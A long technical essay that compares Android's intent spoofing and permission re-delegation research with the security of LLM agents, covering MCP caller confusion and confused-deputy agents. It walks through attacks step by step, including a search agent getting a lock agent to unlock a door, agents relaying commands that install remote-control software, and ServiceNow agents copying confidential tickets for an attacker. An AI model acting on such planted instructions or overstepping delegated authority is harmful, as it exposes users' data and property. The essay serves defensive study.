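Since Android 12, released in 2021, Google has required developers to state whether other apps may call parts of their app, instead of guessing for them. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, the rule covers every activity, service or broadcast receiver with a filter in apps written for that version or later, and an app that omits the statement will not build or install. *Behavior changes* recommends saying no in most cases, except for the screen that opens the app.

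Requiring an explicit choice also removes a source of confusion described in Android Developers' *android:exported*. The default differed between types of component and had changed over the years, so the same app could expose a component on one phone but not on another. For example, content providers were public by default up to Android 4.1.1. Developers can still make the wrong choice, and the new requirement does not apply to apps written for older versions of Android.

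In 2022, Google tried to go further with Android 13 by requiring explicit intents from other apps to match the recipient's filter, much as Cozzette and colleagues had recommended. In June, a developer complained on the Google Issue Tracker that even Google's sample app had stopped working. Wu later switched the rule off in Android's source code in *Revert intent filter matching enforcement* because Samsung had reported that it made apps crash.

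The rule returned in Android 16, in 2025, as an option that the receiving app's developer can turn on. It now comes with a second rule, under which an intent without an action matches no filter. Android Developers concede that the option will protect only apps whose developers know about it and turn it on, and they plan to make strict matching the default eventually. Their list of changes for Android 17, which came out in 2026, does not include this change.

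Android 16 introduced one protection that is on by default for all apps. It targets intent redirection, in which an attacker puts a second intent inside the first and the receiving app launches it. Android then treats the inner intent as coming from the receiving app, so the attacker can open components that the developer correctly kept private. According to Android Developers, Google monitored during development which apps the protection might break, and developers can opt out where it interferes with legitimate uses.

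Android did not require developers to decide who could call a component until ten years after Chin and colleagues' paper, and strict matching is still optional after fifteen years. The main obstacle was compatibility, because many apps relied on the permissive behaviour.

### Identifying the caller

Some components have to be public, so it matters whether they can tell callers apart. Chin and colleagues advise developers to check the caller's identity before doing anything critical. However, according to Chromium's guidance, a recipient generally cannot determine which app sent an intent, except when the sender opened an activity to get a result back.

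Developers have two better options. A service that other apps connect to directly can get the caller's user ID from Android, look up the app it belongs to and check who signed that app. Alternatively, the developer can require a signature permission in the manifest, and Android then rejects callers that lack it. In both cases the operating system supplies the evidence, so the caller cannot simply make it up.

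### One login for every caller

Caller identity matters even more for MCP servers because they usually hold the credentials. When an agent asks a server to post a message on Slack, Slack receives only the server's credential, so only the server can check which agent made the request.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, distinguish three ways in which servers handle this:

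- **No authorisation.** The server runs every tool call it receives.
- **Authorisation once.** The user logs in, or the server loads a credential when it starts. The server remembers this and runs all later calls under the same authorisation, regardless of who sends them.
- **Authorisation by caller.** The server ties the authorisation to a particular caller and requires a new one when a different caller appears.

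Only authorisation by caller keeps callers apart. Huang and colleagues call the weakness of the other two "caller identity confusion".

Suppose the restaurant's owner logs in to the inventory server so that the restaurant's agent can look up tomatoes. If the server records only that someone has logged in, any other program that can reach it can also look up the stock, and perhaps change it. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password or trick a language model, but the server must accept connections from the attacker's program, and the owner must already have logged in.

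Tool calls come from a model, often one that another company runs, and the server cannot rely on that model to track the user's identity and pass it on. Asking the user to log in again for every call would make an agent tedious to use, so developers store the authorisation in the server, where it outlives the conversation it was meant for.

Huang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that MCP allows servers to store and reuse authorisation but does not specify which callers it should cover. They therefore attribute the confusion to server developers rather than to a flaw in the specification. Chin and colleagues could have made a similar argument about Android, where a careful developer could always keep a component private. Many developers did not, and Google eventually changed the platform's requirements.

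### Checking 6,137 servers

To find out how many servers have this weakness, Huang and colleagues built MCPAuthChecker, which works in three stages:

1. It finds the code that runs when a tool call arrives. This is difficult because developers register tools in many different ways, and some servers assemble their list of tools only when they start.
2. It follows the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service. Along the way it looks for an authorisation check and determines whether the check happens once or for each call, and whether it depends on the caller.
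3. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the tool starts the server and sends it a test call. If the call goes through without an authorisation error, the existing authorisation was enough.

In a sample of 100 projects, the tool detected 92.3% of the authorisation checks in Python servers and 90.1% of those in JavaScript and TypeScript servers, with false-positive rates below 5%. When the tool misses a check, it can wrongly count a secure server as insecure.

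Of the 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) handled authorisation insecurely. The paper's category breakdown gives different totals, 3,160 insecure out of 5,714, so "about half" is a safer summary. The weakness appeared in every category, and popular projects were not consistently more secure than obscure ones.

Huang and colleagues analysed published code and tested it on their own machines, not on servers in use, so the 46.4% does not mean that an attacker could break into half of all MCP servers. Many MCP servers run as local processes that exchange messages only with the application that started them. The researchers tested these through a proxy, which gave every server the same interface. A missing check is much less serious on a server that only one application can reach than on one that is open to the internet, and the 46.4% does not separate the two.

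The confirmed cases give a better idea of the danger. Among 87 MCP projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars each, Huang and colleagues found eight, or about 9%, with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. That share is far below the headline figure. Other people had already reported two of the flaws, and the developers of a third project had fixed theirs in the latest release. The other five were still going through disclosure, though one maintainer had acknowledged the report and worked with the researchers on a fix. Similarly, when Chin and colleagues checked ComDroid's warnings by hand, they confirmed far fewer flaws than the tool had flagged.

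In the larger collection, Huang and colleagues describe several kinds of exposed server. One passed a caller's input to a command-line program without authentication. It also failed to validate the input, so authentication would have limited who could attack it but not fixed that bug. Others let any caller control a browser, or the mouse and keyboard. Some servers for Slack and Amazon's cloud logged in at start-up with powerful credentials and used them for every caller.

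### Central checks and separate checks

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between MCP and Android to Android's fixed checkpoints for resources such as the camera, which work however an app's developer wrote the code. MCP has no such checkpoints, because its tools vary too widely for a single set of permissions and developers have no standard kit with authorisation built in. Each server's developer writes their own checks and may put them in the tool itself, in the code that distributes calls or in a helper function. A server may have checks for some of its tools but not others.

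The contrast holds for the camera but overstates Android's protections as a whole. Android also let developers decide who could call their own components, which is where intent spoofing arose. An MCP tool is more like an exported component than like the camera. But Android gave developers a reliable way to enforce their decisions, such as a signature permission, while the developer of an MCP server has to build the equivalent.

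For now, Huang and colleagues suggest tying each connection to a particular caller when it opens and checking every later call against that record. They note that a login through OAuth, a common standard for granting one program access to another, is not enough to distinguish callers. Their sample code compares the client's name with a stored one, which helps only if the name has been verified. They also suggest running servers in a sandbox that limits access to files, commands and the network. This reduces the damage when a server acts for the wrong caller, but it does not identify the caller.

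### AppFunctions: a caller check in the operating system

Android now has its own system, AppFunctions, for offering tools to agents, and the operating system controls which callers may use them. According to 9to5Google, AppFunctions is part of Android 16 and comes with a programming library. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* describes it as the mobile equivalent of MCP tools. For example, a notes app might offer a function that creates a note.

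The developer marks the functions the app should offer, and the library lists them in a file. Android uses the file to index the functions available on the phone. An agent searches the index, chooses a function that suits the user's request and calls it with the necessary arguments, as Android Developers explain.

The agent needs a special permission to discover or run functions. Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions* describes the callers as "trusted, system-privileged applications", so an ordinary game should not be able to call the notes app this way. A second restriction protects the app from calls that try to bypass the index. CommonsWare's *App Functions and the Android 16 DP1 Musings* (2024), a programmer's look at the first preview of Android 16, notes that only a system process can connect to the service through which an app runs its functions.

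With these restrictions, a developer who forgets to write a caller check does not open the function to every app. This reverses the default of 2011 and spares developers a task that many MCP server developers have neglected. However, an independent agent cannot use the functions unless it obtains the necessary privileges, whereas an MCP server can accept any agent its operator chooses.

AppFunctions has had little use so far. Android's reference pages still call it an experimental preview, and in May 2026 only selected testers could use it with Google's assistant, Gemini. The permission also controls only which agents may call. If a web page gets Gemini to create a note or send a message that the user never asked for, the request still passes Android's permission check because Gemini is an approved caller.

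## Using another component's permissions

Long before Gemini existed, ordinary apps could get past Android's permission check this way, by having an app with the right permission act for them.

### Requester, deputy and protected call

*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) calls the app that makes a request the "requester" and the app that carries it out the "deputy". In the paper's example, the deputy has the user's permission to send text messages and offers other apps a function that notifies someone by text. When a requester without that permission calls the function, the deputy makes the protected call, asking Android to send the message. Android checks the deputy's permissions and allows the call, although the user never gave the requester permission to send texts.

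This can happen in three ways:

- The developer exposes an internal function by accident, so the deputy obeys apps that its developer never had in mind.
- The developer exposes a function on purpose, but an attacker calls it in a context the developer did not expect. Hardy's compiler belongs here, because Tymshare did not expect users to name the billing file.
- The developer tries to let other apps use only part of a permission and gets the limit wrong. For example, an app might agree to text only the user's contacts but compare the numbers carelessly.

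The definition of permission re-delegation covers only protected calls that the deputy makes for a requester. If an app looks up the phone's location for its own purposes and later passes it on, Felt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, a data leak. The requester does not have to be the less privileged app overall. Two apps may each have a permission that the other lacks, so either can serve as the other's deputy.

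### Attacks on Android's own apps

Felt and colleagues surveyed 872 apps to see how many might be deputies: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it held permissions and had a service or broadcast receiver that any other app could call. They left out activities because they were interested in attacks the user would not see. By this measure, 320 apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

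The survey relied on manifests, so it would have missed apps that checked their callers in code. This probably made little difference, because Felt and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen apps with public components and found only one that used such a check to protect a service or receiver.

An app at risk is vulnerable only if a request from outside can reach a protected call. Felt and colleagues checked the 11 core apps with a tool that disassembled each app, mapped which methods called which, and searched the map for paths from a public component to a protected call. They then wrote test attacks for the paths it found and confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in five apps. Every attack ran in the background and showed nothing on the screen.

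One of the five was the Settings app. When the user pressed a button to turn on Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking, the app's interface sent a message to a broadcast receiver in the same app, which turned the feature on. But the receiver accepted this message from any app, so a game with no permissions could turn on GPS tracking, although Android classed the permission for doing so as dangerous. Another was Desk Clock, which accepted a request for an alarm with no end time and would then ring, vibrate and keep the phone awake until the user killed the app.

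The tool could not follow some common programming structures, and Android's documentation of its permissions was incomplete, so the core apps probably had more flaws than these. Felt and colleagues attacked only the core apps, so their result does not show how many of the other 309 apps at risk were vulnerable. They also looked more closely at 20 random apps from the whole collection and found that five were intentional deputies and four were accidental ones (one app was both). One accidental deputy accepted the location of a file from any app and loaded the file as an update to itself. Its developer apparently expected only the company's own website to supply the location.

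Felt and colleagues reported the 15 vulnerabilities to the Android team, which confirmed and fixed several. They also proposed a general defence, IPC Inspection, which reduces a deputy's permissions when it receives a message from a less privileged app.

### The same problem in Android 8.1

Gorski (2020), in *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, looked for re-delegation in the system services beneath the apps. These are more than 100 background programs through which apps reach the phone's functions. They often call one another, and a service that receives such a call usually gets the identity of the calling service instead of the app that started the chain. If the first service checks its callers less strictly than the second, an app can go through the first service to reach something the app could not call directly.

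Gorski built a tool called ARF that compares the permission checks at the two ends of such a path. In Android 8.1.0, ARF narrowed 15,483 suspicious paths to 490, which Gorski then checked by hand. In 320 of these, the deputy worked properly, for instance by passing on only a harmless part of the data. The other 170 were vulnerable and started from 86 different deputies.

The figure of 86 overstates the problem. Fourteen of the deputies lacked some other kind of check and did not re-delegate anything, and 55 let an app keep the phone awake without the permission for that. Some of the remaining 17 were more serious. One let any app add itself to a list of apps that could use the network and keep the phone awake, which normally takes a decision by the user or the system. Another let an app block access to the unlock screen. Gorski reported all the paths to Google but did not build attacks to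 confirm them.

A follow-up paper, *FReD*, by Gorski, Thorn and colleagues, searched for services that open protected files on behalf of apps and confirmed 12 confused deputies on three devices running Android 10. Five of the flaws received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and were rated moderate. So the problem persisted in Android for at least eight years after Felt and colleagues described it, and in code written by people who knew the platform well.

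### A search agent that opens the front door

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) carries the idea over to agents in a short formula. Let R be the set of all permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

For example, an employee asks an agent to list everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it needs access for administrative work. If the agent answers, it is a confused deputy, even though no prompt injection was involved.

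In this formula the requester is a logged-in user, but it can also be another agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a smart lock in AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which a message from one agent goes to all the others. The household already has an agent that controls the locks. The user installs a third-party web-search agent and cannot see its developer's instructions, which tell it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The next time the user searches for something, the search agent broadcasts that request, and the lock agent unlocks the door.

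The search agent never had access to the lock. The lock agent worked as its developer intended, except that it carried out a command from a search tool. The flaw closely resembles the one in Settings, where the receiver was meant to act on a message from Settings' own screen but acted on the same message from any app.

Ji and colleagues also showed that the attack can work through an honest search agent. An attacker can plant the request in a web page, and the agent may pass it on after reading the page. They got the attack to work on two more systems, including one whose agents message each other individually. They also designed SEAgent, a set of enforced rules, to block such chains of requests. They give no success rates for these demonstrations, so it is unclear how often a lock agent would comply.

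### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to measure this. They wanted to know whether a model would run a command that installed remote-control software on a test computer, and whether the answer depended on how the command arrived. They tried three routes:

1. They gave the command directly to an agent that could use the computer's terminal.
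2. They hid it in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question.
3. They hid it in a document read by an agent without a terminal, which then had to ask a second agent that had one.

The two versions of the paper report quite different results.

| Route of the command | Vulnerable models, earlier version (of 17) | Vulnerable models, later version (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
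| Directly in the prompt | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Hidden in a document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Through another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

Most of the models appear in both versions, and they did not become that much easier to attack in between. The later version tests each model with six prompts, runs each prompt up to three times, and counts the model as vulnerable if any run succeeds. With 18 attempts, an attack that works only 10% of the time would succeed at least once against about 85% of models, assuming the attempts are independent. The percentages therefore show how many models an attacker can eventually beat, but they are a poor guide to how often a given attempt works. The third route was still clearly effective, since the best of the six prompts worked on all 18 models.

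Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents and will run commands for them that they would refuse from a person or a document. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. In the later version, only three models resisted either of the first two routes, so only those three could go on to run a command they had previously refused. The first two routes also surrounded the command with pressure to obey, which might make a model more likely to refuse, whereas the first agent in the third route passed on the bare command. And the second agent's only job was to carry out instructions from other agents, so it is not very surprising that it did, particularly as the researchers deliberately gave their agents only minimal security instructions.

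The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that the model is unlikely to provide much protection by itself if a developer gives an agent a powerful tool and tells it to do what other agents ask. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical, with subagents carrying out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them.

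The attack's success depended heavily on the tool. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test on three models with a tool that could only check whether another computer was responding. None of the second agents ran the malicious command, because each model picked out the address it needed and dropped the rest. The attack worked on all three again when the tool gave access to a program that could start other programs.

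### Tests from 2026

The models in that experiment date from mid-2025 or earlier. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested a related weakness in two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers changed the products only by making the main agent delegate work to a subagent. They then planted false facts and counted how many the system adopted.

Without a subagent, Codex and Claude Code both resisted false facts accompanied by a note claiming authority. With a subagent, Codex adopted 44 of 180. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted 22 of 180 by itself, and a system that used it as a subagent adopted 20. That system was about as easy to fool as its weakest model, even though a stronger model directed it. Results varied widely between attacks. Repeating a false fact never worked on Codex, but presenting it as a correction worked 172 times out of 180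 even without a subagent. The same attack worked on Claude Code 31 times.

Accepting a false fact is less serious than unlocking a door, and these attacks did not use another component's permissions. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* therefore confirms that delegation can still make newer products vulnerable, but it does not show that their subagents would run a malicious command.

*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes attacks that are closer to borrowed permissions, although the requester is a file and not an agent. A skill is a package of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a new task. The researchers tested 11 agents and verified 104 vulnerabilities in which text from an untrusted skill led the agent to misuse its own authority. In 49 of them, an attacker could get a command to run, and most of the others exposed or changed files. The main tests used permissive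 settings, with nobody approving each step. Eight of the agents offered approval settings that covered 89 of the vulnerabilities, and 31 of those 89 remained exploitable.

An agent may also exceed its authority simply because it has a suitable tool. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents in simulated systems used tools they had access to in ways that went beyond the task another agent had delegated to them. Lupinacci and colleagues had summed up a similar observation as "capability implies permission". *Permitted but Unauthorized* recommends enforcing the limits of a task below the model, where the model's judgment cannot override them.

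### ServiceNow's Now Assist

The best-documented case in a commercial product involves ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work. AppOmni, a security company, reported in 2025 that attackers could use this feature to reach records they weren't authorized to access.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One categorised tickets. The other could read, create and change records. Costello then played an attacker with a low-privilege account, who could create tickets but not read other people's. The attack went as follows:

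1. The attacker created a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to categorise the attacker's ticket.
3. That agent read the description and recruited the second agent.
4. The second agent read the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could see them.

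ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to send data out by email.

The attack worked because the agents ran with the privileges of the administrator, who had started the conversation, and not those of the person who had written the ticket. This rule is often sensible and would have prevented the salary problem, since an agent with the employee's privileges could not have opened the personnel database. But it offers no protection when the instructions come from someone other than the user. This would not be a confused deputy under the formula from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, because the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. Under Felt and colleagues' broader idea of a requester, however, the attacker was the requester and the administrator's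 agents were the deputies.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The standard language models supported discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team automatically, and each published agent was visible to the others. The agents also had to be allowed to act without a person's approval. AppOmni advises companies to separate agents into small teams and to require approval for powerful tools. It sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it described the settings and steps in enough detail for others to check.

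ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. It clarified its documentation but, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, did not plan to change the product. Costello agreed in a sense, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI".

### Who has a reason to fix it

Felt and colleagues did not expect developers to solve re-delegation voluntarily. Most developers are not security experts, and an attack through a deputy doesn't harm the deputy. If a game misuses Desk Clock, the phone's owner loses sleep, but Desk Clock keeps working. Adding a check takes effort and may break something. Gorski found an example in Android's fingerprint service. According to a comment in the code, the developers had left out a permission check because it would have caused unexpected errors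 in apps, and someone should restore it later.

ServiceNow's response suggests that companies selling agent platforms can have a similar incentive. The records at risk belonged to its customers, and it left the customers to change the settings. It also had more to lose from a stricter default, because discovery between agents is one of Now Assist's selling points. An Android developer who closed an accidentally public component usually gave up nothing of value. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) describes the same dilemma for agents that follow the instructions in a software project's documentation. Users want agents to do this, so restricting it makes them less useful.

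The kind of flaw also affects whether it gets a CVE entry. Costello also found a flaw in how ServiceNow verified users' identities, described in *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)*, and that one did get an entry. Broken authentication is plainly the vendor's mistake. When an agent acts on a ticket's text, the vendor can more easily argue that the agent is working as intended and that the customer should have configured it differently. These examples come from only one company, and other vendors may respond differently.

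A business that runs an agent with its own credentials has a much stronger incentive. If a stranger persuades the tomato supplier's agent to reveal what other restaurants pay, the supplier suffers the loss. ServiceNow's customers are in the same position, and they can change the settings. But AppOmni says that agents often end up on the same team without the customer realising it, and customers are unlikely to change a default they don't know about.

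### A path in the code and a decision by a model

On Android, permission re-delegation follows a fixed path through a program. The Settings receiver turned on GPS tracking whenever any app sent it the right message. A tool could find this path without running the program, and once the developer added a check, the same attack always failed.

The lock agent has no such path. Its developer gave it a tool for unlocking doors and let it receive messages, and the model connects the two when it reads a request. It may comply with the request on one run and refuse on the next. *You Told Me to Do It* found such compliance in all four model families it tested. The paper attributes it to the way developers build agents to follow instructions and says it is "not an implementation bug", so there may be no faulty line of code to repair.

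Half of Felt and colleagues' method therefore works for agents. A company can list the agents that hold sensitive tools and accept messages from less trusted sources, just as Felt and colleagues listed apps with both permissions and public components. But it cannot search the code to find which of these agents are vulnerable. Many of the listed Android apps were presumably safe because no path led from the public component to a protected call. With an agent, it is safer to assume that a request can reach any tool the model is free to use.

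Testing also gives less certainty. Repetition failed to fool Codex in all 180 attempts, but that result is still statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 2.0%, which might be worthwhile for an attacker who can send thousands of messages. One advantage of the variation is that a model can refuse a suspicious request that Settings would always have carried out.

Conventional code around the model can restore some of Android's predictability. A tool that can only contact another computer cannot unlock a door, whatever the model outputs. It therefore helps to measure the model and the code around it separately. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) does this in a chain of four agents, recording both whether an attack compromised the targeted agent and whether the harmful action went ahead. Without the first measurement, a low rate of harmful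 actions could mean either that the attacks failed to compromise the agent or that they succeeded and a later check blocked the action.

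## Reducing the recipient's permissions when a message arrives

Developers of deputies have little reason to prevent permission re-delegation, so Felt and colleagues designed IPC Inspection to have Android prevent it instead. IPC stands for inter-process communication, which on Android mostly means intents. IPC Inspection reduces a deputy's permissions without examining the message or the deputy's code, so it also protects apps whose developers don't know about the problem.

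### The rules of IPC Inspection

Let P(X) be the set of permissions that app X currently holds. Felt and colleagues define how this set changes:

1. When an app starts, P(X) contains the permissions that the user granted it.
2. When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, D keeps only the permissions that both hold at that moment. The new P(D) is the intersection P(D) ∩ P(R).
3. R's own permissions stay the same.

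The intersection contains only permissions that D already had, so a message can remove permissions from D but cannot add any, even if the requester has many more than D.

The losses add up over several messages. If R₁ and R₂ both message D, D keeps only the permissions in P(D) ∩ P(R₁) ∩ P(R₂). Losses also pass along chains of messages. If R₁ messages R₂, and R₂ then messages D, D loses every permission that R₁ lacks, even though R₁ never contacted D, because R₂ had already lost those permissions.

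Starting another app counts as sending it a message, but returning a result does not, so R keeps its permissions when D replies. The rules cover only permissions that the user controls, such as access to the camera, not access to an app's own databases.

Felt and colleagues relate this reduction in permissions to Biba's low-water-mark model from 1977, in which a program that takes in less trustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust.

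### Two messages between three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C start with the permissions {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {b, d, e}. A sends a message to B, and B then sends one to C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | {a, b, c} | {b, c, d} | {b, d, e} |
| After A messages B | {a, b, c} | {b, c} | {b, d, e} |
| After B messages C | {a, b, c} | {b, c} | {b} |

For example, suppose A is a research agent that can browse the web (a), read mail (b) and read the calendar (c). B is a scheduling agent that can read mail, read the calendar and send mail (d). C is a mail agent that can read, send and delete mail (e). After the two messages, C can only read mail.

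B and C could both send mail at the start, but they lost that permission because the chain began with an agent that lacked it. A malicious web page that has taken control of the research agent therefore cannot use the other two to send mail. But the research agent also cannot get the mail agent to send a legitimate report to a colleague, because IPC Inspection reduces permissions regardless of the request in the message.

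The order of the messages matters. If B had contacted C before hearing from A, C would have kept {b, d} and could still have sent mail. This is reasonable because A would not yet have influenced B.

### Fresh instances and singletons

These rules would be very annoying if Android ran only one instance of each app. If a game sent the mail app a message while the user was writing an email, the mail app would be unable to send the email. Felt and colleagues therefore have Android start a new instance of the recipient app for each message. The new instance runs in its own process with reduced permissions, while the instance on the user's screen keeps all of its permissions. Android can skip this step if the sender already has all of the recipient's permissions.

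Some apps can't run as multiple instances at once. Android's music player, for example, has to keep track of one playlist. Its developer can declare it a singleton, and Android then delivers every message to the same instance. Each message removes any permissions its sender lacks, and the app doesn't regain them until it exits.

A long-running singleton can soon become useless. If the mail agent from the example receives messages in turn from agents that hold {b, d}, {b, e} and {d}, its own permissions shrink from {b, d, e} to {b, d}, then to {b}, then to nothing. If it had handled each agent separately, it would have kept at least one permission each time.

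An attacker could also strip a singleton of its permissions on purpose. To prevent this, a developer can list the permissions that a sender must hold, and Android rejects messages from apps that lack them. An older system let an app restore its own permissions after checking a message. Felt and colleagues decided against this because they feared that developers would simply restore permissions whenever an error occurred.

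### What the prototype stopped and what it cost

Felt and colleagues built IPC Inspection into Android 2.2, where it stopped every attack they had developed against the core apps, including those on Settings and Desk Clock. It also passed their other tests, in which an unprivileged app sent a privileged one every type of message Android offers. They wrote all of these attacks themselves, so the results do not show how well the prototype would resist someone trying to get around it. IPC Inspection does not address data leaks, which they treated as a separate problem.

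IPC Inspection burdens apps that work together legitimately. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner to identify the beer. Beer Cloud did not have permission to use the camera, so IPC Inspection would have removed that permission from the scanner when it received Beer Cloud's request. To keep the feature working, Beer Cloud's developer would have had to ask users for camera access that the app itself never used. The restriction would not have made anyone safer, because the scanner already asked the user before it did anything sensitive.

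ScrobbleDroid posted the songs a user had played to the website last.fm. It got the songs from the music player, which is a singleton, so the player's developer should accept requests only from apps with all of the player's permissions. ScrobbleDroid would therefore have needed four more permissions, although the part of the player it used did not need all four.

In the random sample of 20 apps, 11 were requesters, intentional deputies or both; six of these were requesters. The developers of the 11 might have had to change their apps, though Felt and colleagues expected the changes to be minor. They suggested that Android could instead ask the user to lend a permission for a single request. Their prototype recorded which requester had caused each loss of permissions, so Android could have told the user why it was asking, but they did not build the dialog.

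*AdSplit* (2012), a paper on separating advertisements from apps, points to a more basic problem: IPC Inspection gives a deputy no way to deliberately offer a safe version of a dangerous operation. *Regulating Access to System Sensors in Cooperating Programs* (2018) similarly calls a complete ban on re-delegation "overrestrictive".

### Android did not adopt it

In *SCLib*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2018) compared the main defences against attacks through exposed components and listed IPC Inspection among those that phone makers had not adopted. They attributed this to concerns about compatibility and performance. Such defences require changes to Android itself and monitor messages between all apps, including those that need no protection. This explanation comes from the researchers, not Google, but it fits the problems that stricter intent matching later caused.

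*A Permission-Dependent Type System for Secure Information Flow Analysis* (2017) also notes that Android neither tracks chains of calls between apps nor passes on the caller's permissions. Android 12 added the closest feature to such tracking. According to Android Developers, an app that fetches protected data for other apps can declare the chain of apps that will receive it, and Android then checks that each has permission. The app has to set this up itself, so the feature does not help when a deputy is careless.

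The problem that IPC Inspection was meant to solve still exists. In *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries*, Christan (2026) tested Google's own apps on Android 17 and found privileged components that used protected resources for a caller without checking whether the caller was allowed to use them. Christan chose components where flaws seemed likely, so the study does not show how common such flaws are.

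Browsers adopted a narrow version of this idea. By 2011, when one website opened another in an embedded frame, Firefox, Safari and Chrome took away the embedded site's permission to see the user's location. The user then had to approve access again.

### Would it work for agents?

IPC Inspection would have stopped the search agent from getting the front door unlocked. The search agent had no access to the lock, so the lock agent would have lost its own access before its model read the message. This protection would not have depended on how persuasive the message was or how often the model gives in to such requests. A developer could also imitate Android's fresh instances by starting a new sub-agent for each request, with an empty context and only the tools that the requester may use.

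The rule works less well between companies. The restaurant's agent has no access to the supplier's stock database, so under a strict intersection, the supplier's agent would lose its own access as soon as an order arrived and could not sell anything. The supplier could exempt the database, as IPC Inspection exempts an app's own databases, but then the rule would not stop a customer from asking what other restaurants pay. The supplier needs a deputy that reveals the stock but not other customers' prices, the kind of safe interface that *AdSplit* found missing.

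The exemption for replies is also a bigger problem for agents. Web pages, emails and support tickets usually reach an agent as results of its own tool calls, which IPC Inspection would treat as replies. An agent therefore has to lose permissions when it reads untrusted content, even content it requested.

### Withdrawing tools after untrusted input

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this idea to a whole session. Until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

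- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An email assistant that reads spam, sees the whole inbox and sends messages has all three properties, so a spam email could make it forward private messages to an attacker. Its developer could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, deny it access to real data, or have a person approve messages to strangers. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session if the change is one-way. For example, it could research something on the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta gives no measurements of how well this works, and warns that users may approve requests without thinking.

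*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a mechanism that resembles a singleton. After an agent reads untrusted content, software outside the model marks the agent's context as contaminated. The agent can still summarise or classify text, but the software blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them. The model cannot declare the context clean itself, so the agent regains its abilities only after a context reset or a check by an external procedure.

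*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that withdrawing tools can be completely effective under certain conditions. The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted content. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent would not also reveal. Agents meet this standard, whatever their plan, if first reading untrusted content causes the system to permanently revoke every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance.

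The timing of the withdrawal matters. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, then loses its tool for sending messages. An injection in the email can make the agent send the secret just before it loses the tool. Withdrawing the tool after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret is still too late, because the agent may remember other private data from earlier. Only withdrawing the tool before the agent reads the email protects against every such injection. IPC Inspection likewise reduced the deputy's permissions before delivering the message.

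Dongol's definition does not measure usefulness. An agent that loses its sending tool after reading an email can't reply to it, but the reference agent loses the tool too, so the comparison shows no difference. An agent that could do nothing would count as secure. The proof also doesn't cover systems of several agents, so it supports withdrawing permissions after a message from another agent only by analogy.

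### Keeping one agent away from untrusted text

A system can avoid some of these losses by giving untrusted text to a separate model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. When such text needs processing, the privileged model calls a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model corresponds to the fresh instance with reduced permissions, and the privileged model to the instance on the user's screen.

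Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, built and tested a system of this type, called PFI. In their example, a user asks for the date and place of a conference to be emailed to someone:

1. The trusted agent searches the web. PFI stores the results and shows the agent only labels for them.
2. The trusted agent starts an untrusted agent with a fresh context and asks it to extract the date and place.
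3. The untrusted agent reads the page and answers. PFI replaces the answers with labels too.
4. The trusted agent calls the email tool with these labels, and PFI inserts the actual text.

Before the email goes out, PFI warns the user that it contains untrusted data. PFI also asks for approval before the trusted agent follows instructions from such data, for example to install a program.

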